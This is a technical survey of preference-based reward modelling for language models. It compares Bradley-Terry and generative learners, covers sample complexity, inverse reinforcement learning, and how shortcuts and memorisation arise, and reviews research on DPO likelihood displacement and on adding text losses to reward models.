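A discriminative learner can also be trained to estimate this quantity. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, propose splitting up the pairs, labelling each answer as a winner or a loser, and training an ordinary classifier. Its logit serves as the reward, which they interpret as the log-odds of winning a randomised comparison. They argue that this is good enough because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That holds when a developer uses the reward to pick the best of several answers, but less so in RLHF with a KL penalty, where the optimal policy weights each answer by exp(r/β), so the size of the gaps between rewards affects how far the policy moves.

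Sun and colleagues also derive the Bradley–Terry model without assuming anything about how answers are distributed. In their account, each answer has a true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If it follows a Gaussian distribution, they follow an older model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The Bradley–Terry model can fit the preferences well because the difference between the biases is logistic, so a good fit is no evidence that winners and losers are independent.

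### What the loss converges to when no scores fit

Some preferences don't have the Bradley–Terry form. Suppose annotators prefer a to b 70% of the time, b to c 70% of the time, and c to a 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because a would have to score higher than itself.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over all pairs of answers, of the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the predicted one. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. With unlimited data, the learner therefore recovers the true preference probabilities if the Bradley–Terry form holds, and otherwise finds the closest approximation of that form. The generative objective also minimises a KL divergence, but between the true and modelled distributions of whole triples of prompt, winner and loser.

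If the data include each pair of answers in the cycle equally often, the closest approximation gives all three answers equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is then off by 20 percentage points, however much data the developer collects.

The approximation also depends on which pairs the developer chooses to compare. If 80% of comparisons are between a and b, and 10% are between each of the other pairs, the Bradley–Terry learner predicts that a beats b 66% of the time and beats c 58% of the time, but a actually beats c only 30% of the time. A generative learner that assumes independence does worse on both pairs, predicting 78% and 66%.

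Pukdee and colleagues tested their result by adding cycles to synthetic data without changing the best Bradley–Terry approximation. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached that approximation, and their typical error fell from 0.25 to 0.07. But the average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Without the cycles, it fell from 6.9 to 2.8.

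### How many comparisons does it take?

The number of comparisons a Bradley–Terry learner needs depends on what Pukdee and colleagues call margin and connectivity. The margin of a pair is the difference between the two answers' true scores. The learner ranks a pair correctly as long as its estimate of that difference is off by less than the margin.

Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons determine the score differences that matter at test time. For any two score functions the model could represent, we can divide their disagreement about score differences on the training pairs by their disagreement on the test answers. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take. If it is low, two reward models can agree on almost all the training data and still rank the test answers differently.

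In the simplest case, every answer has its own separate score, and the comparisons form a graph with answers as points and comparisons as lines between them. If the graph falls into unconnected pieces, connectivity is zero, because the comparisons don't fix the scores in one piece relative to those in another. Sun and colleagues note that preference datasets for language models are in this situation, since they typically compare each answer only once. That gives N/2 comparisons for N answers, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. A reward model can link the pieces only through features that different answers share. For a linear head on fixed features, connectivity is low if the training pairs hardly vary in some direction in which the test pairs vary a lot.

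The two quantities combine in a lower bound on accuracy. For any threshold k, with high probability,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D · C / (k² · λ)

Here λ is the connectivity, D is a constant, and C reflects the flexibility of the model class and shrinks as the dataset grows. Halving the connectivity doubles the penalty, and halving the margin threshold quadruples it. Making the model class more flexible can't raise the connectivity, because the lowest ratio is then taken over a larger set of functions.

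Bounds of this kind are more useful for identifying what helps than for estimating how much data a real model needs. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on fixed embeddings converges to the true reward, up to a constant. They also bound the error in the preference probabilities, measured by a version of KL divergence. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this bound shrinks as n^(−v/(v+d)), where n is the size of the dataset, d is the number of embedding dimensions, and v describes how smooth and regular the true preferences are. With d = 4,096 and v = 10 (an invented value), doubling the dataset would lower the bound by less than 0.2%. Reward models evidently learn faster than this, presumably because real preferences depend on far fewer than 4,096 directions.

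In experiments on 16 synthetic items, Pukdee and colleagues increased the smallest margins between true scores by spacing the scores evenly without changing their order. Accuracy rose, especially with few comparisons and on the pairs that had been closest. They then varied how good the losing answers were. Connectivity was 3.3 when the losers were a uniform sample, 0.03 when nearly all were very poor, and 0.006 when nearly all were very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

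They also trained four linear heads on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each using 10,000 pairs from a different public preference dataset. They tested all four heads on pairs from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, after relabelling the test pairs with a strong existing reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
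| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits its higher connectivity. But four datasets are weak evidence. HH-RLHF had larger margins and higher connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF but did slightly worse, although that difference is within the noise. The connectivity estimates also look unreliable. In theory, connectivity is 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet the estimate for UltraFeedback tested on UltraFeedback was 0.0009, lower than the estimate for SHP.

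### Adding preferences to samples

Preferences can also help a learner estimate a distribution. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a learner that sees n pairs of independent samples from an unknown distribution, each labeled with the preferred sample. The labels depend on the same unknown parameters as the samples. In the paper's main example, the sample that is more probable under the distribution tends to be preferred. This set-up has no separate p₊ and p₋, since both samples come from the distribution the learner is estimating.

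From samples alone, the error of the best estimate shrinks like 1/√n. A natural way to use the labels is to add a preference loss to the likelihood loss. For a pair with winner w and loser l, this gives

loss = −log p(w) − log p(l) − log σ(log p(w) − log p(l))

If the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, this is the full maximum-likelihood estimate. Its asymptotic variance is lower than without the labels, provided that changing the parameters in any direction changes the preferences, but the error still shrinks like 1/√n. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with known variance, the figures reported by Jourdan and colleagues imply that the labels add about 17% to the information in the samples, which lowers the variance by about 15%. However, in their simulations with up to 10,000 pairs, the estimator with noisy preferences did worse than the one that used only samples.

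Noiseless labels can improve the rate to 1/n. In the Gaussian example, the more probable sample is the one closer to the mean, so each label shows which side of the pair's midpoint the mean is on. After n pairs, the mean must lie between the nearest midpoint on its left and the nearest one on its right. With a variance of 1, these two midpoints are about 3.5/n apart on average. For 10,000 pairs, the gap is about 0.00035, while the average of all 20,000 samples typically misses the mean by 0.007.

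Jourdan and colleagues prove that any estimate consistent with all the labels achieves the 1/n rate, up to logarithmic factors, under several conditions. The model must be correctly specified, and the labels must always favour the truly better sample. Any two parameter settings must disagree about some pairs that occur, and the labels must be informative about every direction in which the parameters could be wrong. Near ties must be common enough, because they narrow down the parameters most. The linear approximation of each label's constraint around the true parameters must also not rule out anything that the exact constraint allows. Under a further condition, they also show that no estimator can improve on 1/n except by a factor that depends on the problem and its dimension.

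Gaussian distributions with known covariance satisfy these conditions when preferences follow log-probability, but exponential distributions do not, because they make smaller values more probable whatever their parameter. The smaller sample is therefore always preferred, and the label carries no information about the parameter.

These conditions are far from those of preference data for language models, where annotators often disagree. The rate also holds only when the number of samples, n, is large relative to the number of dimensions, d. For Gaussians, n must be well above d², which is about 17 million when d is 4,096. Text is discrete, and Jourdan and colleagues leave discrete distributions as an open problem.

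Implicit reward models have a further difficulty because their reward subtracts the log-probability under a reference model. In the Gaussian case, the label then depends only on the direction from the reference parameters to the true ones, not the distance. This violates the condition that labels be informative in every direction, so the proof of the faster rate does not cover rewards like DPO's.

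### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, meaning examples of a person doing the task, and uses no rejected answers. The maximum-entropy version assumes that the person is noisily rational, so that better actions are more likely but not certain. If the person writes one answer to a prompt, this assumption gives

p(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′))

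where the sum runs over every answer the person could have written. In tasks with several steps, the expected future reward of each action takes the place of r. As Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, explain, the learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood, choosing the one that makes the observed actions most probable.

If only two answers are possible, this formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Both methods therefore assume the same kind of noisy choice, but an annotator chooses between two given answers and a demonstrator chooses among all possible ones. Rearranging the formula gives r(x, y) = log p(y | x) plus a constant for each prompt, so learning from demonstrations requires a model of the whole distribution of demonstrated answers. This is half of the generative approach, because it models the distribution of good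 answers but not of bad ones.

Without bad answers for comparison, a learned reward can favor features that are equally common in good and bad answers. Suppose 60% of good answers and 60% of bad answers open with a polite phrase. The density ratio gives the phrase no reward because the two frequencies cancel. A reward learned from demonstrations alone gives it log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, because the assumption of noisy rationality implies that a person who usually writes the phrase values it.

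The inferred reward depends heavily on the assumed model of human behaviour. Hong and colleagues ask how much an error in that model can distort the reward. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the model's predictions, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions are continuous, for any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation and for every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value.

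In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines which numbers are worth more, with a low θ favouring low numbers. The person behaves as the model predicts unless θ is below 0.001, in which case they overweight a tiny interval around one number, say 0.9, by a factor of a billion. If the learner observes the choice 0.9, θ is almost certainly below 0.001, but under the assumed model, that choice is evidence that θ is high. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the person picks from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model is still nearly right on average.

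This example requires the human's quirk to sit exactly on the observed action. Hong and colleagues consider that unlikely in practice and give a condition that rules it out. Both the human's behaviour and the assumed model must be strongly log-concave, which means that the log-probability of any action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Under this condition,

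expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence

For example, if c = 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. So a better human model guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error.

A single comparison between two answers does not meet this condition if the reward has more than one parameter, because it gives information about only one direction in parameter space and its log-probability is flat in the others. Over many comparisons, the average Bradley–Terry loss for a linear head can curve in every direction. Low connectivity is a sign that the loss curves very little in some direction.

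Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the assumed model of a person affect the inferred reward. They used small grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, with simulated people who misjudged the physics, were short-sighted or were still learning the task. They also modelled real players using demonstrations from ten people, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The reward error fell as the assumed model came closer to the players' actual behaviour, and no small model error caused a large reward error. Each test involved inferring only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the results are weak evidence about language models, which have many parameters.

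Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, dispute the optimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which real data rarely provide, and leave largely open when strong log-concavity holds. They also criticise the squared distance between rewards. Doubling a reward changes no decisions, but the result can be far from the original, while a reward close to zero is near its negative, even though the two recommend opposite behaviour. They instead use a distance that never exceeds 1 and is zero only if two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

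By this measure, even a slight error in the assumed dynamics of the environment or the person's assumed discount rate can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more, at which the two rewards are nearly unrelated. A wrong assumption about how noisy the person's choices are does no harm, because it only rescales the reward. These are worst-case results over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of them. The results about discounting and dynamics also matter less for a reward model that scores a complete answer at once, because it needs neither assumption.

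Another of their results does apply to reward models. No behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward, including the noisily rational one, can guarantee a good reward if people's behaviour deviates even slightly from the model, because people with weak but opposite preferences behave almost identically. If one reward implies that annotators choose a over b 50.5% of the time and another implies 49.5%, a deviation of one percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred ranking. This is the problem of small margins again. More comparisons help if the deviation is due to chance, but not if it comes from a consistent bias in how annotators choose.

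## Why does a preference loss learn something different from a likelihood loss?

If winners and losers are independent and data are unlimited, the Bradley–Terry loss and a pair of likelihood losses produce the same score. Developers have limited data and stop training after a finite number of steps, so the result also depends on how each loss changes the model during training. Here "generative" and "discriminative" have their classical meanings.

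### What the two answers have in common

A preference loss doesn't change when the same amount is added to both scores. Liu and colleagues point out that, for a linear head, comparisons therefore identify only the weight directions that change the difference between two answers' scores. If both answers in every training pair are in English, a feature that marks English text gets no gradient, and its weight keeps its initial value. The reward model will still score an answer in French, but no training pair tests whether that score is comparable to the scores of English answers.

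A generative learner does learn from features that winning and losing answers share. Its model of winners and its model of losers both learn to give English a high probability, and what they have in common cancels in the density ratio. The preference data contain no French, so for a French answer the ratio is no more trustworthy than the scalar score. But both models will probably give the answer a low probability, so the developer can tell that it is unfamiliar, which a scalar score alone doesn't show.

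### Pairs that the model already ranks correctly

When the winner's score exceeds the loser's by m, widening the gap lowers the Bradley–Terry loss at a rate of σ(−m) per unit, which is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this fading as "implicit hard-example mining", since training concentrates on the pairs the model has not yet mastered. Those pairs include mislabelled ones, so late in training a growing share of the gradient can come from annotators' mistakes. Once a single feature is enough to rank a pair confidently, the model also learns almost nothing more from that pair about its other features.

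The gradient of a likelihood loss also shrinks as the model learns, but separately for each token. If the model gives the observed token a probability of p, the gradient on that token's logit has size 1 − p. Many tokens in natural text stay uncertain, so their gradients stay well above zero. If half of the good answers open with "Yes" and half with "The", the best a model can do is give each a probability of 0.5, and every example still produces a gradient of size 0.5 on the logit of its opening token. The gradients from different examples cancel only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. An answer of 300 tokens also supplies 300 predictions to learn from, while the label on a preference pair carries at most one bit.

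### Weights that never stop growing

A preference dataset is separable if some setting of the weights ranks every training pair correctly. On such a dataset the Bradley–Terry loss has no minimum, because doubling those weights doubles every reward gap and lowers the loss further. Small preference datasets are easy to separate, since a linear head on 4,096 features can fit almost any 4,096 pairs.

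Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go. Their theorem is about logistic regression trained by gradient descent, so it covers a linear head on fixed features if each input is the difference between the winner's features and the loser's. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the weights grow without limit and their direction approaches that of ŵ. Once all gaps are large, a pair's loss is close to e^(−gap), so the pairs with the smallest gaps contribute nearly all of the gradient, and training keeps widening those gaps.

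Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. After t steps, the loss falls like 1/t, but the distance from that direction falls only like 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss shrinks about a thousandfold while the distance only halves. Soudry and colleagues note that the direction can keep improving even while the loss on held-out data rises, because the loss heavily penalizes overconfident mistakes.

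The theorem describes a tendency of reward models more than their final state. According to *Position* (2026), later work extended it from linear models to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. But Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, leads to a different solution. Developers commonly train language models with variants of Adam and usually stop training early.

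A likelihood loss reaches its minimum at finite weights as long as the text remains uncertain, because the model then has to match how often each continuation occurs. But a large enough language model can memorise its training answers and drive this loss towards zero too.

### Accounting for the whole text

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities. At each position, the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to one, so raising one answer's probability must lower that of others. A scalar reward model can raise the scores of all answers at once.

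A likelihood loss also trains the model to predict everything in an answer, including names and phrasing that have nothing to do with quality. The density-ratio reward is then a small difference between two large log-probabilities. Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −600 under the model of winners and −602 under the model of losers (invented figures), for a reward of 2. A 0.5% error in either log-probability is about 3, enough to reverse the sign of the reward. Some errors cancel if both models start from the same pretrained network, but most of the training still goes into predicting text that does not affect the reward. With a preference loss, all of the training goes into learning what separates winners from losers, including differences unrelated to quality.

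### A style cue that always favours the winner

In the earlier dataset, a quality cue appears only in the winner in 49% of pairs, only in the loser in 9%, and in both or neither in 42%. The Bradley–Terry learner gives this cue a weight of ln(49/9) = 1.69. Suppose we add a style cue, such as bullet points, that every winner has and every loser lacks.

Write s for the weight on style and q for the weight on quality. The gap is s + q when quality favours the winner, s − q when it favours the loser, and s when it is tied. Any s larger than q ranks all the training pairs correctly, so the data are separable and s grows without limit. For large s, the average loss is close to

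e^(−s) · (0.49 e^(−q) + 0.09 e^q + 0.42)

The best q no longer depends on s. It is the value at which 0.49 e^(−q) equals 0.09 e^q, so q = ½ ln(49/9) = 0.85, half of its value without the style cue. It is smaller because the downward pull on q from pairs in which quality misleads now grows exponentially as q rises, instead of levelling off as it does without the cue, so the terms balance at a smaller q.

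Soudry and colleagues' theorem implies the same result. The shortest weight vector with a gap of at least 1 in every pair has a style weight of 1 and a quality weight of 0. The learned quality weight therefore comes only from the bounded remainder, and its share of the total weight shrinks towards zero as the style weight grows.

If gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, the quality weight is about 0.80 by the time the style weight reaches 5. When two new answers have the same style, the model still ranks the better one first, but gives it a 69% chance of winning instead of 84.5%. When only the bad answer has bullet points, the model gives it a 98.5% chance of beating the good one.

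This calculation assumes that the model can use both cues from the first step. But a network may learn to detect bullet points long before it can recognize a correct figure. If the style gap has reached 5 while the quality weight is still zero, the gradient on quality is 0.0027, about 75 times smaller than the initial 0.20.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named the general phenomenon gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of it for wide networks that behave almost linearly. In these networks, when two features overlap in the examples they explain, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one.

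As a remedy, *Gradient Starvation* proposes replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on the square of the output. This helped on several image-classification tasks, but it would backfire here. A reward model's output is the gap, and the penalised loss is lowest when all gaps are equal, which the model achieves by giving quality a weight of exactly zero. When a style cue explains every label, a loss based on labels alone does not reward the model for using anything else.

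A generative learner that estimates each cue's frequency separately still finds the quality cue in 70% of winners and 30% of losers, so it gives that cue the same weight of 1.69. The style cue does not affect this estimate. But the learner relies even more heavily on style, giving it a weight of 13.8 with 1,000 pairs and one imaginary example added to each count to avoid dividing by zero.

| Learner | Quality weight | Style weight |
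|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss, no style cue in the data | 1.69 | none |
| Bradley–Terry loss, part of the way through training | 0.80 | 5 |
| Bradley–Terry loss, in the limit | 0.85 | grows without limit |
| Separate frequencies, 1,000 pairs | 1.69 | 13.8 |

The intact quality estimate is better only if the independence assumption holds. Suppose the quality cue were actually a stock phrase that appears in 70% of answers with bullet points and 30% of answers without them, regardless of quality. The training data would be identical, because every winner has bullet points, but the correct weight for the phrase would be zero. The Bradley–Terry learner's weight of 0.85 would then be closer to correct than the intact estimate.

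A language model fitted to each class predicts each token from the ones before it, so it does not treat the cues as independent and does not produce the clean estimate that independence allows. To score an answer with bullet points, the model fitted to losing answers has to predict the text that follows them, although none of the answers it was trained on contain any.

### What reward models memorise

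Real datasets contain many partly reliable cues rather than one perfect one. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured which pairs a Bradley–Terry reward model memorizes and which it can predict after training on other pairs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, 25 times on each of two datasets, using a different part of the data each time. PRISM has 57,900 pairs, with answers from 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs, with all answers from one model. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and held out for five. They split the data by user, so the model was never tested on a pair from someone whose other choices it had trained on.

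Their measure of memorisation for a pair is

(average probability of the human's choice when the pair was in training) − (the same average when it was held out)

If a reward model gives the human's choice a probability of 0.95 after training on the pair and 0.40 otherwise (invented figures), the memorisation is 0.55. If the model predicts 0.95 either way, the memorisation is zero, because it learned the answer from other pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three epochs, or passes through the data, to encourage memorisation. Accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one epoch, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.

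They then described each pair using dozens of features, such as the difference in length, and trained a small network to predict memorisation from these features. The results fall into three patterns.

The first concerns how strongly users preferred the winner. Stronger preferences went with higher probabilities for training pairs but made little difference for held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models use their memory on easy pairs, where widening the gap safely lowers the loss, when they should use it on subtle ones. The fading gradient makes this explanation doubtful, since widening a gap from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by less than 0.007. For PRISM, a simpler explanation is also possible, because the loss there included a term based on preference strength, which gave the models that information directly. The Community Alignment models showed the same pattern without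 being given this information, but there the researchers had to estimate preference strength from other users' choices.

The models also memorised incidental details of how the datasets were made. On PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. On Community Alignment, one of the strongest predictors was whether the user had no education beyond secondary school. Almost all such users came from a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or topics that would explain the result.

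The third pattern is closest to the style example. On pairs they had not seen, the reward models favoured longer answers and answers that complied with the request. They got many exceptions right only after training on them, such as pairs in which the user preferred a refusal or a one-word reply. A policy trained on such a reward model mostly produces answers that the reward model has not seen, so the reward model scores them by its general preference for length and compliance rather than by the exceptions it memorised.

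Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment in ten runs with a 3-billion-parameter model. The measurements correlated strongly with those from the smaller model and highlighted the same features. The larger model memorised slightly more and did only slightly better on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions from this about much larger models.

These results are associations, and the estimates are noisy because each pair had five held-out runs. The study also didn't train a generative model for comparison, so it can't show that a likelihood loss would have avoided any of the three patterns. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest testing DPO next as a non-discriminative alternative, but DPO is also discriminative in the classical sense.

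*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence by neutralising surface properties of preferred answers, such as formatting and wordiness, while keeping the content. These edits often substantially changed the gap between a Bradley–Terry model's scores for the two answers, and sometimes reversed its preference. The method then gives less weight during training to pairs whose gap depends heavily on surface properties. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, a benchmark on which surface cues can mislead, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3%, which is worse than guessing, to 50.0%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 49.8% to 54.4%.

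When Liu and colleagues computed the pair weights only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%. This fits the account above, in which a model comes to rely on a shortcut during training. The improved models still learned from a preference loss, so at least part of the problem can be fixed without a generative learner.

### When DPO makes good answers less likely

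An implicit reward model, such as DPO's, combines two of these mechanisms. Its loss depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, like any preference loss, but its parameters define probabilities that have to sum to one. If DPO lowers the probabilities of both answers in a pair, some other answer has to become more likely, whereas a scalar reward model can lower both scores by the same amount without changing any others.

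In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the preferred answers. Several groups had already observed it and attributed it to limited model capacity, long answers or earlier training stages. Razin and colleagues reproduced it by training on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten prompts. Much of the lost probability went to variants of "Yes".

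DPO's loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. A language model computes a token's logit by multiplying the model's hidden representation by a vector that belongs to the token. Suppose these vectors have a single dimension that runs from disagreement to agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden representation in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, which is towards agreement. A move of 2 units changes the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +2, −2 and −3. If their probabilities began at 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, they end at 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01. The loss falls because "No" goes from 8.5 to 23 times as likely as "Never", but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

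The problem arises because "No" and "Never" are so similar that the direction distinguishing them points away from both. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden representations of the two texts, and pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the most similar pairs from the training data prevented this, and worked better than adding a likelihood loss on the preferred answers.

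In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the KL penalty. In RLHF, the penalty compares the policy with the reference model on all possible answers. They prove that restricting the penalty to answers in the dataset leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so both objectives give the same loss. Under the restricted objective, the best policy gives every training answer at most 1/e, or 37%, of its probability under the reference model. This holds if some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high, which is very likely when the dataset contains two answers per prompt.

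Their alternative changes the penalty so that training can no longer reduce it by lowering the probability of training answers. In the new loss, the coefficient β for an answer doubles whenever that answer's probability halves, which resists a further fall. They report that this loss performs competitively with DPO.

Displacement is not always this severe. *ACPO* (2026) tracked the implicit rewards of a model that handles images and text during DPO training. The preferred answers' reward rose, then declined to about +2, while the rejected answers' reward fell to −25. The preferred answers' reward was still positive, which means they remained more likely than under the reference model. Nearly all of the gap of about 27 came from making rejected answers less likely. Displacement does the most harm on tasks with few right answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026)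 lists several studies in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning.

### Adding a text loss to a reward model

A developer can keep the preference loss and add a text-generation loss to limit what it does to the network. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from the observation that a scalar reward model's new head begins with random weights. Early gradients through this head can distort the features that the network learned in pretraining. They therefore keep the original language-model head next to the reward head, with both reading the same hidden representation, and minimise

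(1 − α) · Bradley–Terry loss + α · text loss

The paper tests the DPO loss, a version of it without the reference model, and a loss that raises the probability of the preferred answer. Only the last is a likelihood loss. The paper motivates its method by training a reward model against a policy that tries to exploit it, which gives a formula linking the reward to the policy. In practice, the method drops that formula and lets the reward and policy heads learn separately, so the derivation does not guarantee that the method works.

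The result is still a discriminative learner in the classical sense, because training does not fit the distribution of rejected answers. The same is true of the judge models that add a likelihood loss.

Yang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-it, a small chat model, on pairs from a collection called Unified-Feedback. They measured static accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two other sets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench:

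| Training pairs | Training method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Bradley–Terry loss only | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three such models | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | With DPO loss | 73.8% | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| 400,000 | With likelihood loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Bradley–Terry loss only | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
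| 40,000 | Ensemble of three such models | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | With DPO loss | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| 40,000 | With likelihood loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The gains are largest on HHH-Alignment, which differs from the training data. With 400,000 pairs, the DPO loss helped as much as the likelihood loss, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the language-model head in use, whichever loss trains it. With 40,000 pairs, the likelihood loss was clearly better, as expected if the text of the answers makes up for scarce labels. Freezing the network preserves its pretrained features completely but gave the lowest accuracy, between 64% and 70%, so the features have to change, though within limits.

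The benefit persisted in the larger models that Yang and colleagues tested, all of which had fewer than 10 billion parameters. On RewardBench, a broader benchmark, the likelihood loss raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000 pairs and from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000. An 8-billion-parameter model with all its weights trained reached 87.0%, compared with 84.7% for an existing model with the same base and data.

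The regularised models also performed better when Yang and colleagues used them to pick the best of up to 405 answers and to train a policy, even with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. These tests used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, in place of human judges, so the results show agreement with that model rather than with people.

Later evidence on added text losses comes from policies. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about company filings, using DPO together with a likelihood loss on the preferred answers. The preferred answers' reward stayed almost flat, as intended, and more than 96% of the growth in the reward gap between preferred and rejected answers came from suppressing the rejected ones. Over eight training runs, accuracy at extracting details from filings hardly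 changed. But even with the likelihood loss, accuracy at sorting requests into five categories, a task that the preference data did not cover, fell by 30 percentage points. Yuan ran no version without the likelihood loss, so how much damage it prevented is unknown.

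## Does the difference grow or shrink as models get larger?

Classical theory gives two reasons to expect that size favours learners that are generative in the statistical sense. Experiments with small text classifiers partly support this. The question is still open for reward models because the published size comparisons cover only discriminative designs. Most of those designs improve as they grow.

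### What the theory implies about size

Ng and Jordan's theorems are about linear rules on a fixed set of features. With N = 100,000 examples, going from n = 1,000 features to 4,000 raises their bound on the discriminative learner's excess error, √((n/N) · log(N/n)), by 67%. The corresponding quantity for naive Bayes, √(log n / N), rises by only 10%. This suggests that adding features without adding data hurts the discriminative learner more, although these are upper limits and a real learner's error can be well below them.

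The other reason is that a larger language model describes text more accurately, which reduces misspecification, the generative learner's main weakness. Its asymptotic error should therefore fall towards the discriminative learner's.

Together, the two effects would move the point where the learning curves cross. Suppose the generative learner has already converged, its asymptotic error is higher than the discriminative learner's by g, and the discriminative learner's excess error is √(n/N), where n is the number of features and N the number of training examples. The discriminative learner then takes the lead once N exceeds n/g². Using invented values for the gap g, the crossing comes at 100,000 examples with 1,000 features and a gap of 10 percentage points, and at 1.6 million with 4,000 features and a gap of 5 points. A developer with 500,000 examples would then do better with the discriminative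 learner at the smaller size and the generative one at the larger.

No theorem guarantees the second effect, because a better model of text need not be a better classifier. The log-loss of a model of text and label together is the loss on the text plus the loss on the label given the text. Suppose a larger model lowers the total loss on a 300-token answer by 15, or 0.05 per token. Guessing between two labels with equal probability gives a loss of only log 2, or about 0.69. If the smaller model did no worse than guessing, at least 14.3 of the 15 comes from predicting the text better.

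A good classifier can be a bad model of text. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) point out in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that mixing the same unrelated distribution into every class leaves the classifications unchanged, although the model's samples look more like the unrelated material as more of it is mixed in. In their experiments on photographs, however, the generative loss and the classification accuracy improved together.

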